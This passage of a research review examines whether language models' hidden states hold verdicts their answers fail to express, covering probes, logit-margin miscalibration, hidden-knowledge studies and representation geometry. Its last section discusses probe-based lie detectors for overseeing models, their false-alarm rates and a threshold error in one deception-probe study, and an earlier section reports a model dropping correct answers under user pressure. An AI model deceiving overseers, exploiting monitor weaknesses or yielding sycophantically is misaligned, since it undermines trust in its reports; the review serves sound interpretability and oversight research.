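| Absent | low | low | neither, because there is no verdict to read |

"Absent" means only that a linear probe detects no verdict. The model might still encode a verdict nonlinearly, or reach one if it could reason in writing first.

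### A model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They filled in 30 logical structures for each of 20 subject areas, which produced 600 arguments. For each argument, they tested the true conclusion and a false one that differed by a single change in meaning. Most changes reversed a statement. A few swapped two names, so the false conclusion contained the same words as the true one.

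The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so exactly half its answers were right. Villuri and colleagues fitted a probe to 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap between the conclusion and the premises.

The logit margin had an AUC of 0.887, so the model's output scores still contained most of the verdict. But the margin was always positive, meaning YES always scored higher than NO, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold, again testing it only on structures left out of the fitting, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The new threshold was about 2.93, which means an answer should have counted as a yes only when the model favored YES over NO by at least about 95% to 5%.

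The probe was right 89.8% of the time, about 40 points more often than the model's answers. The threshold accounts for about 31 of those points, so most of the loss came from miscalibration. The other 9 points matter more than the small difference in AUC suggests, because the probe made only about half as many errors as the corrected margin (10% against 19%).

The results for two larger models show different faults:

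| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Margin with a fitted threshold (accuracy) | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Forced choice (accuracy) | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Free text (accuracy) | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The 8-billion-parameter model's free text was less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model's. The larger model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies, which Villuri and colleagues counted as wrong. It was right in 93.7% of the rest. They present the fitted threshold as raising accuracy from 84.8% to 94.2%, but forced choice without any fitting already gave 94.3%, so the improvement came from using forced choice instead of free text.

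A little concealment remained in the larger models. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of them.

**Validity or plausibility.** The probe did not rely on logic alone. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the false conclusions sounded less plausible. For false conclusions made by negating a sentence, the conclusion alone gave an AUC of 0.933. The best evidence that the model used the premises comes from 46 cases in which two things exchanged roles, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The probe's AUC on these cases was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

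### What a misplaced threshold does to consistency

A shifted threshold can make a model contradict itself even if its hidden states keep a statement and its negation apart. Write the two margins as

m(S) = a + b and m(not-S) = −a + b

where a is the model's evidence for S and b is a general lean toward YES. If b is larger than |a|, the model accepts both. With a = 1 and b = 3, the margins are 4 and 2. A threshold of 3 makes the two answers consistent, although nothing about the model's evidence has changed. Qwen3-0.6B behaved much like this. When Villuri and colleagues asked the negated question, it still answered YES to most items, and its accuracy fell to 38%.

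A lean toward NO would instead make the model reject both a statement and its negation. Qwen3.8-27B often did this when Li and colleagues read its answers from the first token. A misplaced threshold may explain this, and an evaluator could test that by fitting a separate threshold for each wording and recounting the contradictions.

Each wording needs its own threshold because the model's lean toward one answer depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some of this is arithmetic, since a model whose margins all have the same sign must score 50% on a balanced set. More informatively, the margin's AUC changed much less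 than accuracy did. For Qwen3-4B, fitting a threshold for each combination cut the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.107 to 0.022, so most of the model's sensitivity to wording had come from the threshold.

For the smallest model, a threshold fitted to one phrasing was 77% to 83% accurate on phrasings with a similar lean, but only 63% to 75% accurate where the lean differed by two standard deviations. Using the median margin as the threshold worked as well as fitting one, but only because half the conclusions were valid. If 10% were valid, labeling every item above the median as valid would mislabel at least 40% of the items.

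Adding worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as changing the threshold. With four examples, the smallest model's average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to about 82%. The margin's AUC barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). Written reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margin could, so it probably improved the verdict itself.

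Arbitrary labels produced a fault that fits none of the three regimes. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, and listed the options in one particular order, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. Reversing every score would have given 0.97, so the model had separated valid arguments from invalid ones almost perfectly but attached the labels the wrong way round, which moving a threshold can't correct.

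### A control that should find nothing

A procedure that found a lost verdict in every model would be useless, so Villuri and colleagues also tried it on a task too hard for the smallest model. The prompt described an ant moving on a grid and gave a final position, and the model had to judge whether that position was correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone could not be used to tell whether it was correct. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

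Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every question. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no verdict to find. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model had computed some of the answers, and its hidden states contained more of that information than its margin did. The gap between the probe and the margin was larger than on the logic task, which is a reason not to assume that small models in general are "mostly miscalibrated".

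### Visible clues in free-form answers

The four measurements work because the answer is a single word. Most claims of hidden knowledge come from a different setting, in which the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tested this setting by asking models to write the conclusions themselves, and compared the probes with a classifier that used only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

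When two other language models judged correctness, the visible features predicted it better than the hidden states of the 4-billion-parameter model did, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818 under strict judging and 0.970 against 0.837 under lenient judging. Adding the hidden states to the visible features did not improve the prediction, because these models usually failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is easy to see in the text.

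The labelling method also changed the result. When Villuri and colleagues first counted answers as correct if they shared enough keywords with the reference, the probes performed about as well as the visible features (0.856 and 0.870, respectively). But a keyword count partly measures what the answer looks like, so a probe could score well by detecting length or vocabulary. Strict judging cut the share of correct answers from 15.7% to 5.5%. These results show that a high probe score can't establish that hidden states contain anything extra during open generation, but they don't rule it out.

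### Earlier claims that models know more than they say

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) fitted probes to the hidden states at the words that contain the answer, such as "Paris" in a longer sentence. The probes detected errors and sometimes identified a correct answer that the model rarely gave. The error-detection tests also included scores computed from the logits and the model's own probability that its answer was true. On new tasks, the probes rarely beat the logit-based scores.

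Orgad and colleagues had models answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose among the answers. They compared the probe's choices with the model's default answer, a random answer and the majority answer, but not with the answer that a logit-based score would have chosen. This evidence for the paper's title is therefore weaker, because it is unclear how much of the improvement required hidden states.

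Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Inside-Out*. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each right answer to a question with each wrong one and counting how often a score ranked the right answer higher. This is close to an AUC within each question. They called knowledge hidden if a score based on the model's internals did better than every score based on its output probabilities.

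"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The best output-based score was P(True), the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. A probe trained on the model's hidden states beat it in all 12 combinations of model and subject. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so 40% could mean a rise from 0.60 to 0.84.

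One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores:

| Proposed answer | Correct | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

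P(True) ranks five of the eight pairs correctly and the probe ranks all eight correctly, a relative gap of 60%. But all the probe's scores are below 0.5, so the usual cut-off would reject both correct answers.

P(True) is close to a logit margin, and a ranking doesn't depend on where the threshold is. Miscalibration therefore can't explain the gap, so this is the best evidence of concealment among the earlier studies. Villuri and colleagues list the margin baseline as a step that earlier work left open, which is unfair to Gekhman and colleagues. Their claim that earlier work did not control for visible features of the answers is better supported. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while P(True) had no training.

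In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the one with the highest probability gave 22.3%. Gekhman and colleagues did not report a P(True) result for this test.

### Errors planted in a calculation

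Two studies from 2026 report much larger gaps than these, but neither included a margin for the verdict it was testing. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) took arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced the answer to an early step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue. Their data contained 1,400 versions of 500 problems. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without written reasoning.

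Probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUC above 0.98 in every case, while the best of six uncertainty measures computed from the output probabilities reached 0.57 to 0.69. The models expressed doubt in only 1% to 2% of cases when they wrote out their reasoning, and never when they answered without it. Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying.

However, a model can be confident about what to write next even when its margin on "Is the previous answer correct?" favors NO, so general uncertainty doesn't measure its verdict on the earlier step. Without that margin, we can't tell whether the models concealed the error, had a misplaced threshold or just weren't asked about it.

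Some of the signal was also visible in the text. When Goel and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens, a probe on one of the models reached an AUC of about 0.91 before the first layer. Each vector at that point depends only on its own token, although they attribute the result to information that the network had already processed. The numbers in the altered problems were apparently enough to identify most of them. The score above 0.98 is better evidence when the probe uses only the last token, because that probe started at 0.5 and improved only after the first layer.

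The same probes could not predict which planted errors would spoil the final answer, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53. This suggests that a signal that detects errors may not predict failures, but the test was narrow. An item counted as spoiled only if the model solved the original version and failed the altered one. The models solved 13% to 31% of the originals, so most of their wrong answers counted as not spoiled.

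Removing the planted error barely improved accuracy either. In one intervention, the models redid the altered step, and the share of cases in which the probe raised an alarm fell from 96–100% to 32–39%. The probe had detected something real about the problem, but it was not the main reason for the wrong answers.

### Sorting requests by what they need

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, studied what a user's request requires of a model that can use tools. They labelled each request by whether fulfilling it requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world, for example by making a booking. These three yes-or-no labels give eight classes. They fitted probes to 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

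The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. The models, which Choo and colleagues call "structured but silent", sorted 54% to 69% correctly when given a prompt that explained the scheme with four examples.

A text-only classifier that counted words and letter sequences got 86.0% right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe got 94.0% right and the model's answers 68.0%, so the text-only classifier closes 18 points of the 26-point gap. Most of the gap may therefore come from learning the scheme from 1,600 examples instead of four. Some of the scheme's rules are hard to guess. For instance, "find a hotel" never counts as a request that changes anything, even if the user obviously means to book one.

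The probes did outperform the text-only classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentioned a report called "Current Stock" but already included the requested number. The probes got 58% to 62% right, and the text-only classifiers got at most 39%. This supports the claim that hidden states represent more than surface wording. It doesn't show that the models failed to express what their hidden states represented, because Choo and colleagues did not report the models' own answers on this set or the logits of the competing labels. They acknowledge that a different prompt might have produced better answers.

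A model's output logits can contain information that its answer does not show. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly reflected things that affected the answer, such as blur. With more of the top logits, a probe could also recover facts that were not in the question, including the sphere's size and material. An evaluator who finds information in the hidden states but not in the answer should check the wider set of logits before concluding that only the hidden states contain it.

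Sometimes a model readily expresses the information but doesn't apply it. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) asked models which of two people is associated with a cultural practice, and then which of them a festival should invite to speak about it. Including a person from the relevant culture affected the first question 3 to 6 times as much as the second. Both effects are in the logits, so this is a difference between two questions rather than between internals and output. Floro and Benedetto also point out that it is debatable whether the first answer should affect the second.

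### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

A model can also lose a correct verdict after writing it down. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri found this in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (April 2026), using logic problems with invented operators. For example, "A BLIF B" is true only if A is true and B is false. The prompt defined each operator with a table and asked for the value of an expression that applied it up to ten times in a row.

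Claude Sonnet 4 answered 31 of 450 seven-step problems incorrectly. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last step's value was "True", but the model gave "False" as its final answer. The same thing happened in 17 of its 19 errors on problems that mixed several operators. When Rao and colleagues gave the model its 31 seven-step solutions in new conversations and asked for the value of the last step, it answered correctly for all of them. GPT-4o answered correctly for 30.

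All the errors were in the direction that a bias toward "False" at the final token would produce, but Rao and colleagues did not measure the logits. A constant bias would also not explain why the errors fell from 31 at seven steps to 5 at eight. Rao and colleagues are guessing when they suggest that seven steps is a critical length for extracting the answer.

They also describe the fault as structural because its rate was about 6% at every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. But when they repeated the original 31 problems at temperature zero, only 46% went wrong in the same way, so it was hard to predict which answers would be affected.

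Errors on 300 problems fell from 34 to none with a more detailed prompt, which made the model look up each step in the table and finish on a line marked "Final answer". The ordinary prompt had told the model to answer with only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote about 350 tokens anyway. The new prompt both removed this conflict and added structure, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

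GPT-4o made a different kind of error on two-step problems. It often answered in a single word, and for one operator it was right only 36% of the time. When Rao and colleagues asked it to show its working, accuracy on that operator rose to 100% in a separate set of 30 problems. The model wrote no reasoning before its one-word answers, so there was no correct written reasoning to lose.

Under pressure from a user, a model can also abandon a correct answer that its written reasoning still supports. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined the moment when Qwen3-32B first gave up a correct answer under adversarial pressure. On three sets of questions, its written reasoning still supported the original answer in 50% to 55% of cases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure was 32%, probably because the final answer there is the last step of the calculation.

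The gap was significantly smaller when the model answered without reasoning, and the paper concludes that reasoning causes the gap. But part of the difference comes from how the gap is measured, since a model that writes no reasoning leaves little text in which the correct answer could appear. Probing the hidden states in both conditions would be a fairer comparison, because it would also show whether the model still encoded the correct answer when it gave in without reasoning first.

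## Why similar internals need not mean similar reasoning

A model's hidden states can encode a correct verdict that its text doesn't express. Even without this kind of error, two networks can give the same output for every input while arranging their hidden states quite differently, or have identical hidden states and give different outputs. An internal measure that predicts consistency in one model may therefore fail in another.

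### The same outputs from different hidden states

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for two-layer linear networks. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden state h = W₁x, and the second turns the hidden state into an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

so multiplying the first layer by Q and the second by Q⁻¹ changes every hidden state from h to Qh but leaves every output as it was. Park and colleagues had to deal with the same freedom before they could measure angles between output vectors.

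Take a network whose first layer copies its input and whose output weights are (1, 1). A stretched version multiplies the first hidden unit by 10 and divides its output weight by 10:

| | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Hidden state for input (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Output weights | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Outputs | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
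| Cosine between hidden states | 0.71 | 0.995 |

The stretched network's hidden states for the two inputs are nearly identical by cosine, yet its outputs are exactly the same as the original network's. Conversely, changing the original network's output weights to (1, −1) makes the outputs 1 and 0 without changing the hidden states or their cosine.

In one of Braun and colleagues' examples, which resembles the taxonomies discussed earlier, a network learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy. In some solutions, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar hidden states. In another, which solves the task equally well, the hidden states form the shape of an elephant. So at least in this kind of network, correct answers about a hierarchy don't require hidden states that reflect the hierarchy.

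### What noise in the weights rules out

Braun and colleagues asked what could rule out the elephant. Good performance on new data can't, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁ and not on how the two layers divide the work. Resistance to noise in the inputs can't either, for the same reason. But resistance to noise in the weights can. If the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the extra error it causes is proportional to

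‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where H holds the hidden states for all the inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The hidden state multiplies any error in the output weights, and the output weights multiply any error in the first layer, so large values in either place make the network fragile.

This cost is 3 + 2 = 5 for the original network in the example and about 201 + 1 = 202 for the stretched one. The lowest possible cost is 2√5, or about 4.47. A network reaches it only if the two hidden states lie on one line and the second is twice as long as the first, matching the ratio of the outputs 1 and 2. The stretched network's hidden states also nearly lie on one line, but they are almost equally long. Rotating the hidden states and the output weights together doesn't change the cost, so the task determines the dot products between hidden states but not their directions. Braun and colleagues call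 such representations task-specific.

Researchers took a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any training image. In separate tests, they rescaled neurons in trained networks or added useless ones. These changes exactly preserved the networks' outputs but made the networks more sensitive to noise in their weights.

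Language models probably can't arrange their hidden states in just any way. Developers commonly penalize large weights, and Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favor small weights may act like a requirement for robustness. But this is only limited reassurance about reasoning, because the task that shapes a model's internals is mostly predicting text. If Nava and Wyart are right about word co-occurrence, a representation can suit that task very well without containing a rule that sparrows inherit the properties of birds.

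### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to produce disorderly internals even when the outputs are excellent. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if it stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, such as separate procedures for counting apples and counting bricks. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when the kind of object changes the count. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

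Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and returns that pixel's color, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The activity of each hidden neuron across all the pixels also forms a picture, which makes the internals easy to inspect. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from them. One Picbreeder network draws a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

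In the Picbreeder network, the hidden neurons show left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the hidden neurons show an irregular patchwork, with no clear symmetry until the output.

Changing individual weights shows the difference. In the Picbreeder network, adjusting one weight can open the skull's mouth, and adjusting another makes it wink. In the copy, changing one weight distorts the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but they also released the full set. They considered the objection that the copy might be orderly along combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Changing all the weights along random directions, which doesn't depend on how the neurons are divided up, produced the same contrast.

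If we treat matching left and right sides as a kind of logical agreement, the copy is consistent in its outputs but not in its internal representations. No test of its outputs could reveal this, because none of its pixels are noticeably wrong.

The difference can matter once training continues. Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. These two networks both compute the absolute value of x when k = a = b = 1:

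f(x) = k · [relu(x) + relu(−x)]

g(x) = a · relu(x) + b · relu(−x)

Suppose further training on positive inputs doubles the slope there. In the first network, k becomes 2, which doubles the slope on both sides. In the second, only a changes, so the output is no longer symmetric. Likewise, if a language model has one shared record of what birds have in common, a correction to that record might also change its answers about sparrows, while a model with separate records would need a separate correction for each bird.

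Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a harder version of this test. They repeatedly trained networks towards a variation of the original pattern and back, using only part of the inputs, then measured the damage on the rest. Networks with a unified representation, which they built by hand or took from Picbreeder, forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. The advantage held only for changes that suited the network's structure. Training towards a very different slope could break the symmetry even in a network built to be symmetrical.

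These experiments show that a network can produce perfect outputs with disorderly internals, but not how often this happens. Each picture network learned only one image, and people had selected or designed the orderly networks used for comparison. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that architecture also matters, because circuits built from reusable parts emerge only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

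### How far the hypothesis applies to language models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence on language models consists of inconsistent answers and other groups' studies of circuits. They did not repeat the weight-changing experiment on a language model. When they asked GPT-3 to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials, but when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. One of the circuit studies found that a model trained on moves from the board game Othello tracked the board using many narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

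GPT-4 no longer made the counting error, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it might still have separate counting procedures that now all work. This possibility makes the hypothesis hard to test through behavior, because errors support it but correct answers don't count against it.

Some direct evidence from small transformers points the other way. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. Each token stood for one combination of the five processes' outputs, and nothing about the tokens revealed that there were five processes. Each process had a three-dimensional state, so tracking every combination jointly would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking the processes separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10.

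The trained model's hidden states used about 10 dimensions, with each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint solution, but a model with 480 gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues made the processes partly dependent on each other, the models still learned to represent them separately first, even though this made their predictions worse. Training on next-token prediction can therefore produce factored internals without any other intervention. Ordinary text doesn't divide neatly into independent parts, so these results don't settle what happens in large models.

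*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, November 2026) describes the evidence about language models as contradictory. Other groups have found smooth, regular internal structures for colors and the days of the week, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. The paper suggests that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere, and it calls for better measures. If this is right, an evaluator who checks a model's internals on a common topic, such as robins, can't assume that the result holds for a rare one, such as an obscure wading bird.

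As a remedy, Sheppard and colleagues also train a second network to compress the first network's internals through a bottleneck and then reconstruct them, and they penalize the first network when the reconstruction is inaccurate. On division modulo 97, a standard test problem, a small transformer trained with the fastest version needed a median of 8,000 steps before it could solve unseen problems, down from 98,000. They have tried this only on small networks, and in the picture networks the results varied with the random starting weights.

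### Models that are most alike where they fail

Separately trained language models often develop similar hidden states, which some researchers take as a sign that the models are converging on the same understanding of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested whether similar hidden states are associated with successful reasoning, using 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday common sense.

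Hidden states from different models can't be compared number by number, because the vectors have different lengths and their axes don't correspond. Usama and Chang used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of problems. Let X and Y hold the two models' hidden states, with one row per problem, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

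CKA is the cosine between two lists, one for each model, of the dot products between the representations of every pair of problems. It is 1 if rotating and uniformly rescaling one model's arrangement of the problems would produce the other's.

CKA measures agreement between models, not representational consistency within one, and it can be low even when the models behave identically. For example, on the four inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the hidden states of the original and stretched networks above have a CKA of only 0.71, even though the two networks compute the same function.

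Usama and Chang called a problem hard if at most 4 of the 14 smaller models solved it and easy if at least 10 did. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones, so their internals were more alike on the problems most of them failed. Adding the two largest models gave almost the same result. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

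CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by a negligible 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work alike, whereas science questions can be answered in many ways. They predict that formal logic should resemble mathematics. If it does, similar internals could be a better sign of sound reasoning in logic than in most other subjects, but they did not test this.

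The paper attributes its main result to models spreading their attention more evenly over hard problems, which makes the hidden states less distinctive. Attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. However, the measure of spread can also rise with prompt length, so longer problems might account for some of the correlation.

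Raw CKA values, like probe scores, need a baseline. Across all 800 problems, untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, and trained models averaged 0.612. A high CKA may therefore reflect the shared transformer architecture, and training seems to make models less alike. The average for trained models varies widely between the paper's analyses, so it is best to compare values within one analysis.

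This caution applies especially to the claim that models read a problem similarly but reach their answers differently. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep" layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274 figure.

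### A weak test of whether models use shared information

Usama and Chang tested whether models use the information their hidden states have in common. They trained a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). When they removed the probe's subspace from the hidden states, 1.5% of the answers changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

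The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. If the subspace contains little information about correctness, removing it should have little effect, whether or not the model uses the information that remains. The 1.5% figure also comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved. If all 14 models took part, that is about one changed answer out of 70. In a larger test, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, 5.5% of the answers changed. The paper reports no comparison with random subspaces of the same size, so we can't tell whether removing one of those would change just as many answers.

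The choice of problems also made the answers unlikely to change. In the larger test, at least 10 of the 14 models, including the one being tested, had solved each problem, so the answers may have been too stable for a small edit to change. It is also possible that a probe that predicts correctness mainly detects how difficult a problem is. A model can use everything it has worked out about the solution without using any record of the difficulty, so even a better probe might lead to few changed answers.

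### Knowing a fact and checking a statement

A single model may also handle the same fact in more than one way. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), using Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the few closed models with published evidence about their internals. They asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered yes, but answered no when they replaced "yellow" with "red".

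Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers yes-or-no questions about the color of a banana. They found two sets of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. "Concordance heads" respond when the stated color fits the banana and activate features for plausible properties, which lead to a yes. "Discordance heads" respond when the color clashes and activate features for false statements, which lead to a no. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model used the obvious method of recalling the banana's color and comparing it with the color in the question.

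To check that the heads affected the answer, the researchers edited the signal that determines where these heads attend in the question about yellow, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from yes to no. Changing a no to a yes took a stronger intervention. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while a single clash may be enough to reject it.

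The same heads helped the model judge whether 18 + 5 = 23. It seemed to recognize that 18 and 23 are five apart, and again there was no clear sign that it first computed the sum. Kamath and colleagues conclude that models have distinct mechanisms for validating an answer and for computing one, in line with earlier work on open models. They call their account of the heads preliminary. It rests on a few prompts, and failing to find a comparison step doesn't prove that there is none. They also didn't trace how the model produces "yellow" when asked what color bananas are.

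The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that the two mechanisms "aren't connected to each other", which the paper doesn't establish. The article also quotes Josh Batson, one of the paper's coauthors, who compares a model that contradicts itself to a book with praise for pizza on one page and for pasta on another, where it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that one central belief lies behind every answer, but a model's mechanisms can share inputs, and training on the same facts makes them more likely to agree.

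If a model uses even partly separate mechanisms to produce answers and to check statements, it could say that bananas are yellow and still reject the statement that they are. Mancoridis and Hitzig's test, in which a model produces an example and then judges it, measures this kind of disagreement using only the model's outputs. Separate mechanisms would also limit what a truth probe can predict. Researchers usually fit these probes to complete statements, so the probes may read the mechanism that checks statements. Such a probe could handle every negation correctly and still fail to predict what the model will say when it has to supply the color itself.

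## Using internal measures for oversight

An evaluator can use a truth probe in two ways. One is to detect lies, by flagging statements that the probe classifies differently from the model's stated answer. The other is to certify reliable reasoning, by treating consistent internal representations as a sign that the model's answers will be consistent, including answers nobody has checked.

A lie detector based on hidden states works only if they still represent a statement as false while the model deceptively asserts it. A certificate requires the hidden states to agree with the output, so the mismatch that makes lie detection possible is a reason to distrust the certificate.

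Suppose a probe correctly classifies 100 statements and their negations as true or false, but the model's own answers contradict each other on 30 of the 100 pairs. Each contradictory pair contains a wrong answer, so a lie detector that compares the answers with the probe's output would flag all 30. A certificate based on the probe's coherence would pass all 100 pairs, including those 30. If the probe's output instead always matched the model's answers, even the wrong ones, the certificate would be accurate but the lie detector would never flag anything.

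A disagreement between a model's answer and a probe doesn't prove that the model is lying. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model answered YES to every question because of a misplaced threshold. A lie detector that compared its answers with the probe would have flagged hundreds of them, even though the model probably wasn't being deceptive.

Most research on using internal measures for oversight concerns detection. The evidence for using them as certificates is weaker, and one finding is a clear reason for caution: written reasoning can remove most of a model's content effect, but it did not significantly change the internal measure that was supposed to predict that effect.

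### Most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest statements, and one statement in 1,000 is a lie. These are the expected results for 100,000 statements:

| | Lies | Honest statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

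tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

where t is the share of lies the detector catches, f is its false-alarm rate and b is the share of statements that are lies. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

Such a detector could still save a reviewer a lot of work. A flagged statement is 87 times as likely to be a lie as one picked at random, and the reviewer would find 95% of the lies by reading about 1% of the statements. But a system that automatically penalized the model for every flagged statement would mostly penalize it for honest ones.

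A high AUC doesn't guarantee even this performance. If the scores of lies and honest statements are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half the lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. To catch 95% of them at the same rate, it would need an AUC of about 0.998.

The threshold is another weak point. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe detected at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney repeated the work, found a fault in how the released code set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. Researchers also often choose the threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on replies to ordinary instructions, which may not resemble the text they want to monitor. If the detector in the example flagged 5% of honest statements, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

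### Benchmarks of deception detectors

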